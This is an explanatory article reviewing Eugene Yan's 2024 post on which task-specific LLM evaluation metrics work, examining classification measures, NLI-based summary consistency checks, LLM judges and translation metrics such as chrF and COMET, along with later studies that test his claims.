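# Eugene Yan on which task-specific LLM evaluations work

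## What did Yan claim, and how can you tell whether a metric works?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to write a continuation or a reply. Companies build products on LLMs, such as a shop's tool for summarizing customer reviews or a bank's system for sorting incoming mail. The same model can handle one input well and fail on the next, so the people who run these products need a repeatable way to score its output. Practitioners call such a test an eval. Many evals are already available as a formula or a benchmark that anyone can download. A team that uses one without adapting it to its own application is relying on an off-the-shelf eval.

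Eugene Yan is a machine-learning practitioner who writes about building products with large language models. According to *Eugene Yan*, a profile by the conference organizer AI Engineer, Yan studied psychology and business in Singapore, worked at IBM, and led machine learning at the online retailer Lazada and at a healthcare start-up. Yan then moved to Amazon and worked on AI products, including ones for summarization, translation and question answering. Yan published *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* on a personal blog on 31 March 2024, while at Amazon, and joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2026.

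Yan opens the post by complaining that most off-the-shelf evals barely correlate with how an application performs and don't separate good output from bad sharply enough for use in a live product. Yan says a team can spend weeks on them and still have no reliable measure. The post then covers five areas and which measures are worth using in each.

| Task | Measures Yan recommends | Measures Yan rejects |
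|---|---|---|
| Classification and extraction | Recall, precision, ROC-AUC, PR-AUC, separation of distributions | Accuracy |
| Summarization | Factual consistency from a fine-tuned inference model, relevance from a model of human preferences, length checks | Word overlap (ROUGE, METEOR), vector similarity (BERTScore, MoverScore), a prompted LLM judge (G-Eval) |
| Translation | Character overlap (chrF), models trained on human ratings (BLEURT, COMET, COMETKiwi) | Word overlap (BLEU) |
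| Copying of protected text | Exact and near-exact overlap with the original | None |
| Toxicity | Share of toxic outputs on ordinary and on provocative prompts | None |

Yan's case relies mostly on discrimination, meaning how well a metric's scores separate good outputs from bad ones, rather than on correlation with human judgment. A score can rise with quality on average over thousands of outputs and still be useless for judging a single one, which is what a guardrail (a check that runs on live output and can block it) has to do. In an appendix, Yan grants that academic papers often report decent correlation between the popular summary metrics and human judgment, but rejects those metrics, partly because good and bad summaries score too close together.

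Yan's sweeping claim about "most" evals is a practitioner's judgment, and he offers no count or experiment to support it. The post does include a case from Voiceflow, a company that makes tools for building chatbots. Using its own test of intent classification (working out what a user wants), Voiceflow found a 10 percent drop in performance when it moved from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to a newer one. That is a good reason to test the task you care about, but it doesn't show that ready-made tests would have missed the drop.

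### Every metric as a yes-or-no classifier

Yan expects LLMs to do well at classification, the task of assigning predefined labels to text, but the post covers it first because of what Yan calls "the meta problem of evaluating evals". For example, a metric might score each summary for factual consistency, meaning whether the summary says only what its source supports. Marking every summary on the wrong side of a chosen threshold as defective turns the metric into a classifier, and anyone with human labels can check its results. The same method works for relevance and toxicity, so one set of measures can be used to evaluate very different metrics.

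Yan still used this approach in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, published in November 2025. The evaluators being tested were now prompted language models, but Yan asked for pass/fail labels wherever the criterion was objective and scored the evaluators against those labels. Pass/fail labels don't record how serious an error is, so a summary that gets a middle initial wrong counts as one failure, the same as a summary that invents a lawsuit.

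For a defect detector, a "positive" is a defective output, because defects are what the detector looks for. Four counts follow. A true positive is a defective output that the detector flags, and a false negative is a defective output that it misses. A false positive is a sound output that it flags, in other words a false alarm, and a true negative is a sound output that it lets through. The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

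- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of defective outputs that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are defective: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that the detector flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Accuracy is the share of all outputs, defective or sound, that the detector gets right.

Yan calls accuracy "too coarse a metric to be useful" and wants it split into at least recall and precision, ideally across many thresholds. In an invented example, a product generates 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are defective, and a detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The detector finds 160 of the 200 defects but also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound outputs. Only about a quarter of its 650 flags are right. Its accuracy is still 0.947, but a detector that never flags anything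 would score higher, at 0.98.

Now give the same detector a batch in which half the outputs are defective:

| | 200 defects in 10,000 | 5,000 defects in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 160 | 4,000 |
| Defects missed | 40 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 490 | 250 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 0.947 | 0.875 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.75 |

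The detector has not changed at all, yet its precision has nearly quadrupled while its accuracy has gone down.

In the 2025 post, Yan recommends Cohen's kappa, shown in the last row, for comparing an evaluator with human labels. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each labeler says "defective", and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. This fixes the worst problem with accuracy, since a detector that flags nothing gets a kappa of zero. But kappa still depends on how common defects are. Yan describes 0.4 to 0.6 as substantial agreement and anything above 0.7 as excellent, so this detector would fall short of "substantial" on the first batch and be "excellent" on the second.

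### Is ROC-AUC robust to class imbalance?

Many detectors output a score between 0 and 1 and leave the threshold to the user. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, summarizes the curve as one number, which is 1.0 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. ROC-AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen defective output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect detector also scores 1.0 on PR-AUC, but random guessing scores only the share of positives in the data, which is 0.02 in the first batch above and 0.5 in the second.

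Yan credits ROC-AUC with being robust to class imbalance, because it rests on the true and false positive rates. Each of those rates uses only one class, so adding sound outputs of the usual kind leaves both where they were. In the example, the two batches share the same point on the ROC curve, and if the same holds at every other threshold, their ROC-AUC is identical. As a statement about the measure, then, Yan's claim is correct. It offers little comfort to whoever has to read the 650 flags. Precision depends on the share of defects, π, as well as on the two rates:

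$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

When π is small, even a low false positive rate swamps the top half of that fraction.

Researchers have argued for years about whether to report ROC-AUC or PR-AUC when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warned that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data because readers misjudge what a given specificity (one minus the false positive rate) means in practice. For the invented detector, the false positive rate of 0.05 sits close to the left edge of the plot and looks negligible. The preference for precision and recall spread widely, often as a rule of thumb. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found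 424 publications that call PR-AUC the better measure under imbalance, 167 of which cite no source for the claim.

McDermott and colleagues hold that the rule is wrong, and their argument starts from a pair of formulas. Let *t* be a threshold set at the score of a randomly drawn positive. Then

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{PR-AUC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

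The data fix the factor (1 − π), so the difference that matters when comparing detectors is the division by the share of outputs that score above *t*. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so PR-AUC weights mistakes there heavily, while ROC-AUC weights every ordering mistake equally. The choice of metric should therefore depend on which mistakes are most serious. They recommend ROC-AUC where missed positives are serious or where nobody yet knows how serious each kind of mistake is, and PR-AUC where false alarms are the more serious mistake and fairness between groups is not at stake.

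The caveat about groups comes from their simulations. When 5 percent of one group and 1 percent of the other were positive, choosing models by PR-AUC favored the group with more positives. In the more realistic simulation, it also lowered the other group's ROC-AUC. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and it was mixed where the two groups had similar rates of positives. For an LLM product, the groups might be languages, with far more defects in some than in others.

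Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested the robustness claim directly in a paper from biology, *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers of different skill on 10,000 items, with positives and negatives in ratios of 1:99, 1:9 and 1:1, and repeated each combination 1,000 times. Each classifier's median ROC-AUC stayed the same across ratios, while its PR-AUC changed drastically. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 or 0.39 depending on the ratio. They also tried correcting PR-AUC by subtracting or dividing out its chance level, but no correction made scores from different datasets comparable. They suggest that anyone who cares mainly about the highest-scoring items compute the ROC area only up to a false positive rate of, say, 0.1, which keeps the metric stable and discards thresholds nobody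 would use.

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, still repeats the older advice that ROC-AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects ROC-AUC for applications that must limit the share of detections that are false alarms. PR-AUC also has a practical drawback. *Resolving power* (2023) points out that a precision-recall curve estimated from a small, imbalanced sample is an imprecise estimate of the true curve.

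The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks outputs, and it stays the same across datasets if the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Richardson and colleagues built that condition into their simulation, but it may not hold in a live product, for instance if a new model makes subtler mistakes than the old one did. Precision measures the share of flagged outputs that are actually defective at a particular defect rate. A team about to switch on a guardrail needs to know precision as well as ROC-AUC. Yan recommends precision too, so the post as a whole doesn't rely on ROC-AUC alone, though Yan leaves PR-AUC out of the closing list without explanation after including it in the opening one.

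The defect rate also matters for reading Yan's results. For an earlier post, *Out-of-Domain Finetuning to Bootstrap Hallucination Detection*, Yan trained a model to spot factually inconsistent news summaries and tested it on 100 inconsistent and 100 consistent ones. At a threshold of 0.8, the best version had a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.91, so it caught 50 inconsistent summaries and raised about 5 false alarms. In a product where 2 percent of summaries are inconsistent, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.17. A balanced test set is still useful because a handful of failures is too few to estimate recall reliably, and Yan asks for at least 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more samples. But the precision from such a set needs to be converted to the product's defect rate, with the formula above, before anyone quotes it for that product.

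### Looking at the scores themselves

Besides the areas under the curves, Yan recommends plotting two histograms on one chart, one of the detector's scores for positives and one of its scores for negatives. Ideally, the negatives cluster near 0 and the positives near 1, with a wide gap between them. Yan worries about a detector that has high ROC-AUC and PR-AUC but whose scores bunch between 0.4 and 0.6, because moving the threshold by 0.05 may then sharply reduce precision or recall.

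This can happen even to a detector that ranks perfectly. If the 9,800 sound outputs score evenly between 0.4 and 0.5, and the 200 defective ones evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, both areas are 1.0 and a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors. But a threshold of 0.55 misses half the defects, and a threshold of 0.45 flags half the sound outputs, 4,900 of them, which lowers precision to 0.04. ROC-AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Yan lists this property, scale-invariance, among its advantages.

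However, bunching is less serious than overlap. Stretching scores from the range 0.4 to 0.6 out to the range 0 to 1 makes the chart easier to read but changes no decision. Bunching is still a risk if live scores run slightly higher or lower than the scores the team used to choose its threshold, because even a small shift then causes many errors. Stretching doesn't help where the two histograms overlap, because the detector is ranking some sound outputs above some defective ones.

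In the fine-tuning experiment, a weaker version of the model, with a ROC-AUC of just under 0.7, had a recall of 0.02 at a threshold of 0.8, or two catches out of 100. Yan blames poor separation, but the threshold also contributed, since a lower one would have caught more. The precision of 0.67 that Yan reports next to the recall apparently rests on three flagged summaries, two of them flagged correctly.

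To put a number on separation, Yan uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. With *M* as the average of distributions *P* and *Q*,

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{\text{KL}(P \parallel M) + \text{KL}(Q \parallel M)}{2}, \qquad \text{KL}(P \parallel M) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

Identical distributions give zero, and no pair gives more than ln 2, about 0.69. Because *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, it is always at least half of *P*, so the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2 and KL(*P* ∥ *M*) never exceeds ln 2. The same limit applies to KL(*Q* ∥ *M*), and so to the average of the two terms.

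Yan's caption for the chart with good separation gives a divergence of 11.078, and the caption for the one with poor separation gives 1.101. Both values are impossible, because even with base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1.

The mistake is in the code at the end of the post. The formula takes distributions, whose probabilities sum to 1, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Statistical Divergence Measures* specifies when it introduces the KL divergence. Yan's code instead uses the raw scores, one per summary. It pairs inconsistent summaries with consistent ones in row order and adds up the results, so the total depends on the order of the rows and grows with the size of the dataset. If 100 inconsistent summaries all scored 0.9 and 100 consistent ones all scored 0.1, the code would return about 18.4. With 200 of each it would return 36.8, though the true divergence is 0.69 both times. A small fix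 would be to sort the scores into bins, divide each bin's count by the total, and compare the bins. The plotting code already draws normalized histograms, but this calculation doesn't use them.

Little in the post depends on these figures. Yan found the divergence hard to interpret, which is unsurprising given what the code computes. He preferred to look at the graph directly, and that advice still holds despite the error.

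Yan also writes that the poor-separation chart shows why n-gram metrics, which count shared runs of words, and vector-similarity metrics, which compare numerical representations of two texts, fail as evals and guardrails: their scores for good and bad outputs are too close together. This inference is harder to accept, because the chart can show that only if its scores come from such a metric, and its caption names neither the dataset nor the scorer. The published plotting code labels the horizontal axis as the probability of inconsistency. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, produces such a probability, but a count of shared words does not. The fine-tuning post contains charts of this kind, made with an inference model on the balanced news summaries, and the poor-separation chart may be one of them, though Yan does not say so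 in either post. If it is, it shows an inference model performing poorly before it had enough training and is not evidence about word overlap. Yan may still be right about those metrics, but checking would require the same pair of histograms, drawn from ROUGE or BERTScore scores on human-labeled summaries.

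## Which summarization metrics did Yan keep, and were they right?

Yan starts with four dimensions for judging summaries, which Kryscinski and colleagues proposed in 2019. Fluency means each sentence is grammatical and easy to read, and coherence means the sentences make sense together. A consistent summary adds nothing new and doesn't contradict the source. A relevant one covers the main points and leaves out minor ones. Yan keeps consistency and relevance but drops fluency and coherence, because a decent LLM gets them wrong in perhaps 1 summary in 10,000. That is an estimate from experience, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, a team would have to read about a thousand summaries to find one failure.

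### Consistency from an inference model

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another text, the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Yan turns an NLI model into a consistency check in five steps:

1. Give the model the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.
2. Take the three raw scores, or logits, that it returns for contradiction, neutral and entailment.
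3. Throw away the neutral logit.
4. Apply a softmax to the other two, which exponentiates each one and divides by their total so that the results sum to 1.
5. Read off the probability of contradiction, and flag the summary if it exceeds the threshold.

With *z* for the logits of contradiction (*c*) and entailment (*e*), the score is

$$P(\text{inconsistent}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_c} + e^{z_e}}$$

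Yan warns that models order their outputs differently. Google's T5 model has entailment at index 1 and Meta's BART has it at index 2, so code written for one may score the wrong output when used with the other.

Step 3 is the questionable one. Suppose the logits are −1 for contradiction, 3 for neutral and 0 for entailment. A softmax over all three puts 94 percent of the probability on neutral, which means the source neither supports the summary nor rules it out. Without the neutral logit, the score is 0.27, and the summary passes at any threshold above that. Yet Yan himself defines consistency as having no new information as well as no contradictions. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) instead use one minus the probability of entailment in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, which would give the same summary a score of 0.95.

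Like Yan, some other researchers drop the neutral class. *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (2024) describes the same two-way formula in SelfCheckGPT, a method that looks for contradictions between several answers from one model. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) held that a summary could be neutral towards its document but must not contradict it. Other work is stricter. The prompt in *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (2023) tells an LLM to mark neutral claims as inconsistent, and Harary, Hirsch and colleagues trained the checker in *PrefixNLI* (2025) on two labels, entailed and not entailed.

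Fine-tuning can make up for the missing class if the training labels count unsupported additions as inconsistent, as Yan's did. One training summary labeled "inconsistent" gives the birth date of the actress Wendy Crewson, which the source passage omits but doesn't contradict. With enough such examples, a model can learn to raise its contradiction score for unsupported additions. Yan never compared the two formulas, so nobody knows how much of fine-tuning's benefit came from this.

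### From 0.56 to 0.85

The post's only experimental result on summaries is a rise in ROC-AUC from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.85. Yan describes the set-up in a 2023 post on out-of-domain fine-tuning. The model was a version of BART already trained on general NLI data. The data were news articles from the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB), each with one consistent and one inconsistent summary. Yan discarded the 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as low quality and split the remaining 500, from a dataset called XSUM, into 400 for training and 100 for validation.

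Ten passes over the FIB training data raised the score only to about 0.69. Yan then started again with three passes over the Unified Summarization Benchmark (USB), which uses Wikipedia text, and got 0.60. Adding the ten passes over FIB raised it to 0.85. The 2023 post gives 0.56 and 0.85 as PR-AUC, while the 2024 post gives them as ROC-AUC. The discrepancy matters little because the validation set was balanced.

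With 100 summaries of each kind, sampling error on the final score is roughly 0.05 either way, far less than the improvement. *Fine-tuning an LLM judge to reduce hallucination*, a webinar by Weights & Biases, which sells machine learning tools, reports the same pattern with a Mistral model. It is less clear what the model learned, since some of the USB labels mark a summary as inconsistent only because an editor later fixed its grammar. In one pair, the only difference is a missing "the". Yan admits that good performance on USB might partly come from spotting such slips.

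The experiment also fits poorly with Yan's advice on data. According to the 2024 post, an NLI model starts to catch obvious errors after a few hundred task-specific samples and probably beats word overlap, vector similarity and LLM judges by then. But the 800 FIB summaries in Yan's training set produced the weak 0.69 on their own, and the strong result needed the Wikipedia data too. FIB is a public benchmark, and its training and validation halves share the same annotators and the same kind of news. The post has no figures from a product, where the sources may be longer and the errors different.

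Source length matters a lot. The sample article in Yan's post has fewer than 150 words. Faujdar and Kadvani ran an NLI model without task-specific fine-tuning on 2,000 summaries from HaluEval, a benchmark with invented errors, where the median source has 3,458 characters. They gave the model only the first 800 characters, and it scored a ROC-AUC of 0.567. Using 1,600 characters raised the score to 0.629, but 3,200 exceeded the length the model was built for, and the score fell to 0.577. They got the best result, 0.683, by splitting the source into chunks, comparing every summary sentence with every chunk, keeping the best match for each sentence and averaging the scores. That took about twenty times as many model calls. The original method processed 3.9 summaries a second on a laptop, or a thousand in about four minutes. With chunking, a thousand would take well over an hour.

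### Relevance, opinions and length

For relevance, Yan suggests collecting human ratings and fine-tuning an NLI model to predict them, or else training a reward model, which scores a summary by how much people would like it. The post's main example of a reward model is work by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 on summaries of Reddit posts. They replaced the text output of a summarization model with a single number, *r*, and trained it on pairs of summaries of the same post *x*. If people preferred summary *a* to summary *b*, the loss for that pair is

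$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, a) - r(x, b)\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the model scores *a* one point above *b*, the loss is 0.31. If it scores *a* one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores back towards the human order. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the numbers have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

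This kind of reward model measures preference, which is not quite the same as relevance. People may prefer a summary because it reads better or contains fewer mistakes, and the model learns those preferences too. Direct ratings of relevance avoid this problem, at least if the raters judge only relevance. Yan reports no results for either approach.

Yan defines consistency and relevance differently for summaries of opinions, such as a shop's digest of customer reviews. Consistency means that the summary matches the overall sentiment on each topic, and relevance means that it covers the topics many reviewers raise. Yan relies on OpinSummEval, a study that compared metrics on 100 sets of eight Yelp reviews and found two kinds of metric most effective.

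One is BARTScore, which uses BART to calculate how probable the summary is, given the reviews:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_t \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the set of reviews, *y*ₜ is the summary's token (a word or piece of a word) at position *t*, and the weights ω are usually equal. The best variant took the reviews as input, predicted the summary and divided the total by the summary's length. This variant needs no human-written summary and no training.

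The other kind uses questions and answers. A program picks a phrase from the reviews, say "battery life", and writes a question whose answer is that phrase. A second model answers the question from the summary alone, and the program compares the two answers. If the summary never mentions the battery, the answers won't match. Yan considers this too complex because it takes separate models to choose phrases, write questions and answer them, plus a way to compare the answers. His objection is to the engineering, since the method's accuracy was among the best in the study, and it matters less now that one prompted LLM can do all those jobs.

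Yan's last check is length. Push notifications and review snippets have limited space, and counting words or characters is enough to see whether a summary fits.

### The case against ROUGE, BERTScore and G-Eval

ROUGE and METEOR (word overlap) and BERTScore and MoverScore (vector similarity) all compare a summary with a reference summary written by a person. Yan objects that someone has to write and check new references for every task. He also cites studies from 2021 and 2023 in which generated summaries were better than the references in two standard news datasets, so matching those references is a strange goal. Finally, he objects that the metrics' scores don't separate good summaries from bad ones well.

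The point about poor references needs qualifying because of how human summaries were scored. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that studies which found LLM summaries more factually consistent than human ones typically counted anything absent from the source as an error. Human writers more often add outside context deliberately, while LLMs more often make things up, so counting both as errors is harsher on the humans. Such additions are still a problem in a reference if the product must stick to its source.

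Some of the evidence on separation that Yan's post lacks now exists. Faujdar and Kadvani compared HaluEval summaries with their sources and found a ROC-AUC of 0.563 for ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared word sequence, and 0.469 for BERTScore. The scores for faithful and hallucinated summaries overlapped almost completely. Yan's complaint is about comparing summaries with references, not sources, but the difficulty is similar because one wrong fact in a long, otherwise accurate summary barely changes the score.

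G-Eval prompts an LLM to reason step by step about a summary and fill in a score, without needing a reference summary. Yan grants that it correlates better with human judgment than earlier metrics did, but calls it unreliable because of low recall, costly because it at least doubles the token count, and insensitive to subtle errors. The post gives no measurements of G-Eval to support these criticisms. It cites HaluEval instead, on which ChatGPT, Claude 2 and other 2023 models told factual summaries from hallucinated ones with only 53.8 to 58.5 percent accuracy.

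Those figures are poor, since guessing gets about half right, but they don't show that NLI is better. Faujdar and Kadvani's single-pass NLI model was 55.3 percent accurate on HaluEval summaries, within the range Yan cited against the LLMs. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports 55.8 percent for a small classifier called HHEM, which took 10 minutes, and 62 to 65 percent for a multi-step method using a 7-billion-parameter LLM, which took about 11 hours. Yan's fine-tuned model might have done better, but the post includes no test of it on HaluEval or of G-Eval on FIB.

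| Yan's verdict | Evidence in the 2024 post |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned NLI works for consistency | ROC-AUC of 0.85 on 200 news summaries |
| Reward models work for relevance | Earlier research, described without results |
| Question-answering metrics are too complex | Yan's judgment, despite good results in OpinSummEval |
| Reference-based metrics separate poorly | Yan's experience |
| G-Eval is unreliable and costly | Yan's experience, plus HaluEval figures for other prompts |
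| NLI beats LLM judges for the money | Yan's judgment, with no direct comparison |

### LLM judges since 2024

HaluEval's 2023 figures are a poor guide to current models. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) reports about 83 percent accuracy for GPT-4.1 on HaluEval, which also includes tasks other than summarization. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which uses a different benchmark, found that GPT-4o scored above 80 percent on English dialogue summaries.

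Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, came close to the direct comparison missing from Yan's post. They gave three LLMs the summaries in SummaC, a collection of six datasets with human consistency labels, and compared their verdicts with those of two NLI-based checkers. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Qwen3-32B clearly beat both NLI checkers overall without fine-tuning. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was about level with them, and Llama 3.1 70B was far behind. So Yan's blanket preference for NLI over prompted judges no longer holds, though a poorly chosen judge can still do worse than NLI. One NLI checker kept its lead on FactCC, whose training examples it had learned from, which is the advantage Yan claims for fine-tuning.

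Haldar and Hockenmaier ran every judge three times with the same prompt and settings. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent each judge was across runs. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 0.8 is a common standard.

| Judge | Self-agreement | Balanced accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
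| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

None of the three quite reached 0.8. Taking a majority vote improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points but tripled the number of calls. Haldar and Hockenmaier advise against switching off the random sampling that causes the variation, because doing so lowered accuracy. But the drop was at most 0.7 points compared with a single run, which is no more than the usual spread between runs. That seems a small loss for a guardrail that must give the same summary the same verdict each time. An NLI classifier has no such sampling step.

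Yan's complaint about low recall held up better, at least for the models of 2024. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four large models to list every inconsistency in a summary. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67 percent of the errors, and 66 percent of the errors it reported were real. The models missed more inconsistent summaries when asked for a yes or no than when asked for a full list, with any listed error counting as a fail.

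The errors LLM judges missed most often were true statements that the source didn't contain. One article mentioned only "an asteroid", and the summary correctly named it as Ryugu. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, the model under test caught 88 percent of the false ones. LLM judges therefore tend to accept additions that match facts learned in training, which is their own version of the neutral-class problem.

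Recall looks better in tests of 2026 models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims from summaries and other texts. The benchmark counts even a true claim as unsupported if the document doesn't back it up. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) used 495 of its claims to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability but no text. GPT-6 Astra wrongly accepted 14.1 percent of the unsupported claims, and Jev accepted 23.2 percent. Their balanced accuracies were nearly identical, at 73.8 and 73.3 percent, because Jev wrongly rejected fewer supported claims. The researchers, who work for a company that builds chatbots, also tried MiniCheck, a small fine-tuned checker, but dropped it when their version performed suspiciously badly. Their study therefore can't show whether LLMs or small checkers do better.

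Yan was right about cost, and still is for frontier models. In that study, GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per 1,000 claims and Jev about 5 cents. Checking a million summaries a month, once each, would cost roughly $8,900 with GPT-6 Astra and $48 with Jev. In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $16 to $32 per 1,000 questions about long documents, and their verdicts matched human labels about 91 percent of the time. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical wait of 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 0.15 seconds for Jev.

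A team can also use the cheap model first and send doubtful cases to the expensive one. Li and colleagues did this on pairs of answers and slightly beat GPT-6 Astra alone at 41 percent of its fee. Do Rosario and Atef matched GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy at about a third of the cost, but sending it randomly chosen claims worked just as well as using Jev's confidence to choose them. Their combined system also let through 19.2 percent of unsupported claims, so it was a weaker guardrail than GPT-6 Astra.

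Yan thought NLI would be hard to beat on return for effort and asked readers to tell him if they knew of anything better. Models like Jev are a serious candidate, since they cost little and need no training data, but they do less well on long news articles. In *GauntletScore* (2026), Hobbs and Hinson, who sell a competing checker, tested two commercial models of this type on the CNN summaries in LLM-AggreFact. The models caught only 37 and 33 percent of the unsupported summaries. On the public leaderboard, a small fine-tuned checker called FactCG-DeBERTa-L had a balanced accuracy of 70.1 on the CNN summaries, while the six systems with the best overall averages scored between 63.9 and 67.8. An unnamed frontier model scored 75.0 on a sample of them. The set contains only 57 unsupported summaries, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance, but these results give no reason to dismiss small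 trained checkers.

Small checkers can also work where a frontier judge would be too slow. Harary and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter NLI model to check a summary as another model wrote it, and to steer that model away from unsupported words. With this help, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model matched the faithfulness and speed of an 8-billion-parameter one while using half the memory.

Yan's advice is about whether to fine-tune an NLI model on a few hundred summaries from one product or use a current LLM judge on the same product. None of these studies compared those two options.

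## How did Yan propose to measure translation, copied text and toxicity?

For translation, Yan follows a public ranking of metrics. Every year the organizers of the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), now a conference, gather translations from many systems, collect human ratings of them, and rank automatic metrics by how well their scores agree with the ratings. BLEU, the most widely used translation metric, finished at the bottom in 2022 and 2023, so Yan leaves it out. The title of the organizers' 2022 report, which *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026) cites, includes the words "Stop using BLEU". Yan instead picks chrF, BLEURT, COMET and COMETKiwi, which ranked higher and which the organizers had adopted as baselines.

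A high rank means that a metric agrees with human ratings, but Yan did not accept such agreement as sufficient evidence for the summary metrics. The post has no histogram or ROC curve for any translation metric, so it doesn't show whether these four separate good output from bad any better than the summary metrics do.

### How the four metrics work

BLEU counts how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference translation written by a person, and it penalizes translations that are too short. A word with the wrong ending counts as a complete miss. chrF avoids this by matching character n-grams, which are runs of one to six characters in the usual setting. Its precision, *P*, is the share of the translation's n-grams that appear in the reference. Its recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the translation. The score combines the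 two:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A higher β gives recall more weight, and the WMT organizers use β = 2.

Suppose the translation is "cat", the reference is "cats", and the n-grams are at most two characters long. All three letters of "cat" and both of its letter pairs appear in "cats", so precision is 1. Three of the four letters of "cats" and two of its three pairs appear in "cat", so recall averages 0.71. The score is 5 × 0.71 / (4 + 0.71), or 0.75, whereas whole-word matching would give zero.

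A translation can score highly on chrF but mean the opposite of the reference if the two are spelled similarly. By the same calculation, "unsafe" scores 0.90 against the reference "safe", well above the score for the missing plural. Yan accepts that chrF misses higher-level aspects of quality but recommends starting with it. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor and doesn't need software to split the text into words first, which helps with languages that have many word endings or no standard spelling.

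BLEURT, which Google published in 2020, is a learned metric, meaning a model trained on human judgments. Its training has two stages:

1. Google's researchers altered 1.8 million Wikipedia sentences to make 6.5 million sentence pairs. They had a model fill in blanked-out words, translated sentences into another language and back, or deleted words at random. BLEURT learned to predict how several existing automatic metrics would score each pair.
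2. The researchers then trained it on human ratings of machine translations from earlier WMT rounds, so that its scores would follow people's judgments instead of those of the older metrics.

The first stage is expensive, so most users download a version that has already completed it.

COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, takes the source sentence as input alongside the translation and the reference. It learns directly from human ratings, without BLEURT's synthetic first stage. Yan's sample code shows why the source might help. The English headline is "Boris Johnson teeters on edge of favour with Tory MPs", but the German translation means that he is completely in favour with them. The reference uses a German idiom that shares few words with the translation, so word overlap can't distinguish this error from a legitimate paraphrase. COMET can also compare the translation with the English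 source.

COMETKiwi scores a translation against its source alone, without a reference. It is the only one of the four that could work as a guardrail, because there is no reference translation for a sentence a customer has just typed. It removes the need for references, but it was still trained on human ratings, a bottleneck Yan credits it with removing. Yan also notes that its license, like those of the newer COMET models, forbids commercial use, which is a serious drawback for the post's intended readers, who ship products.

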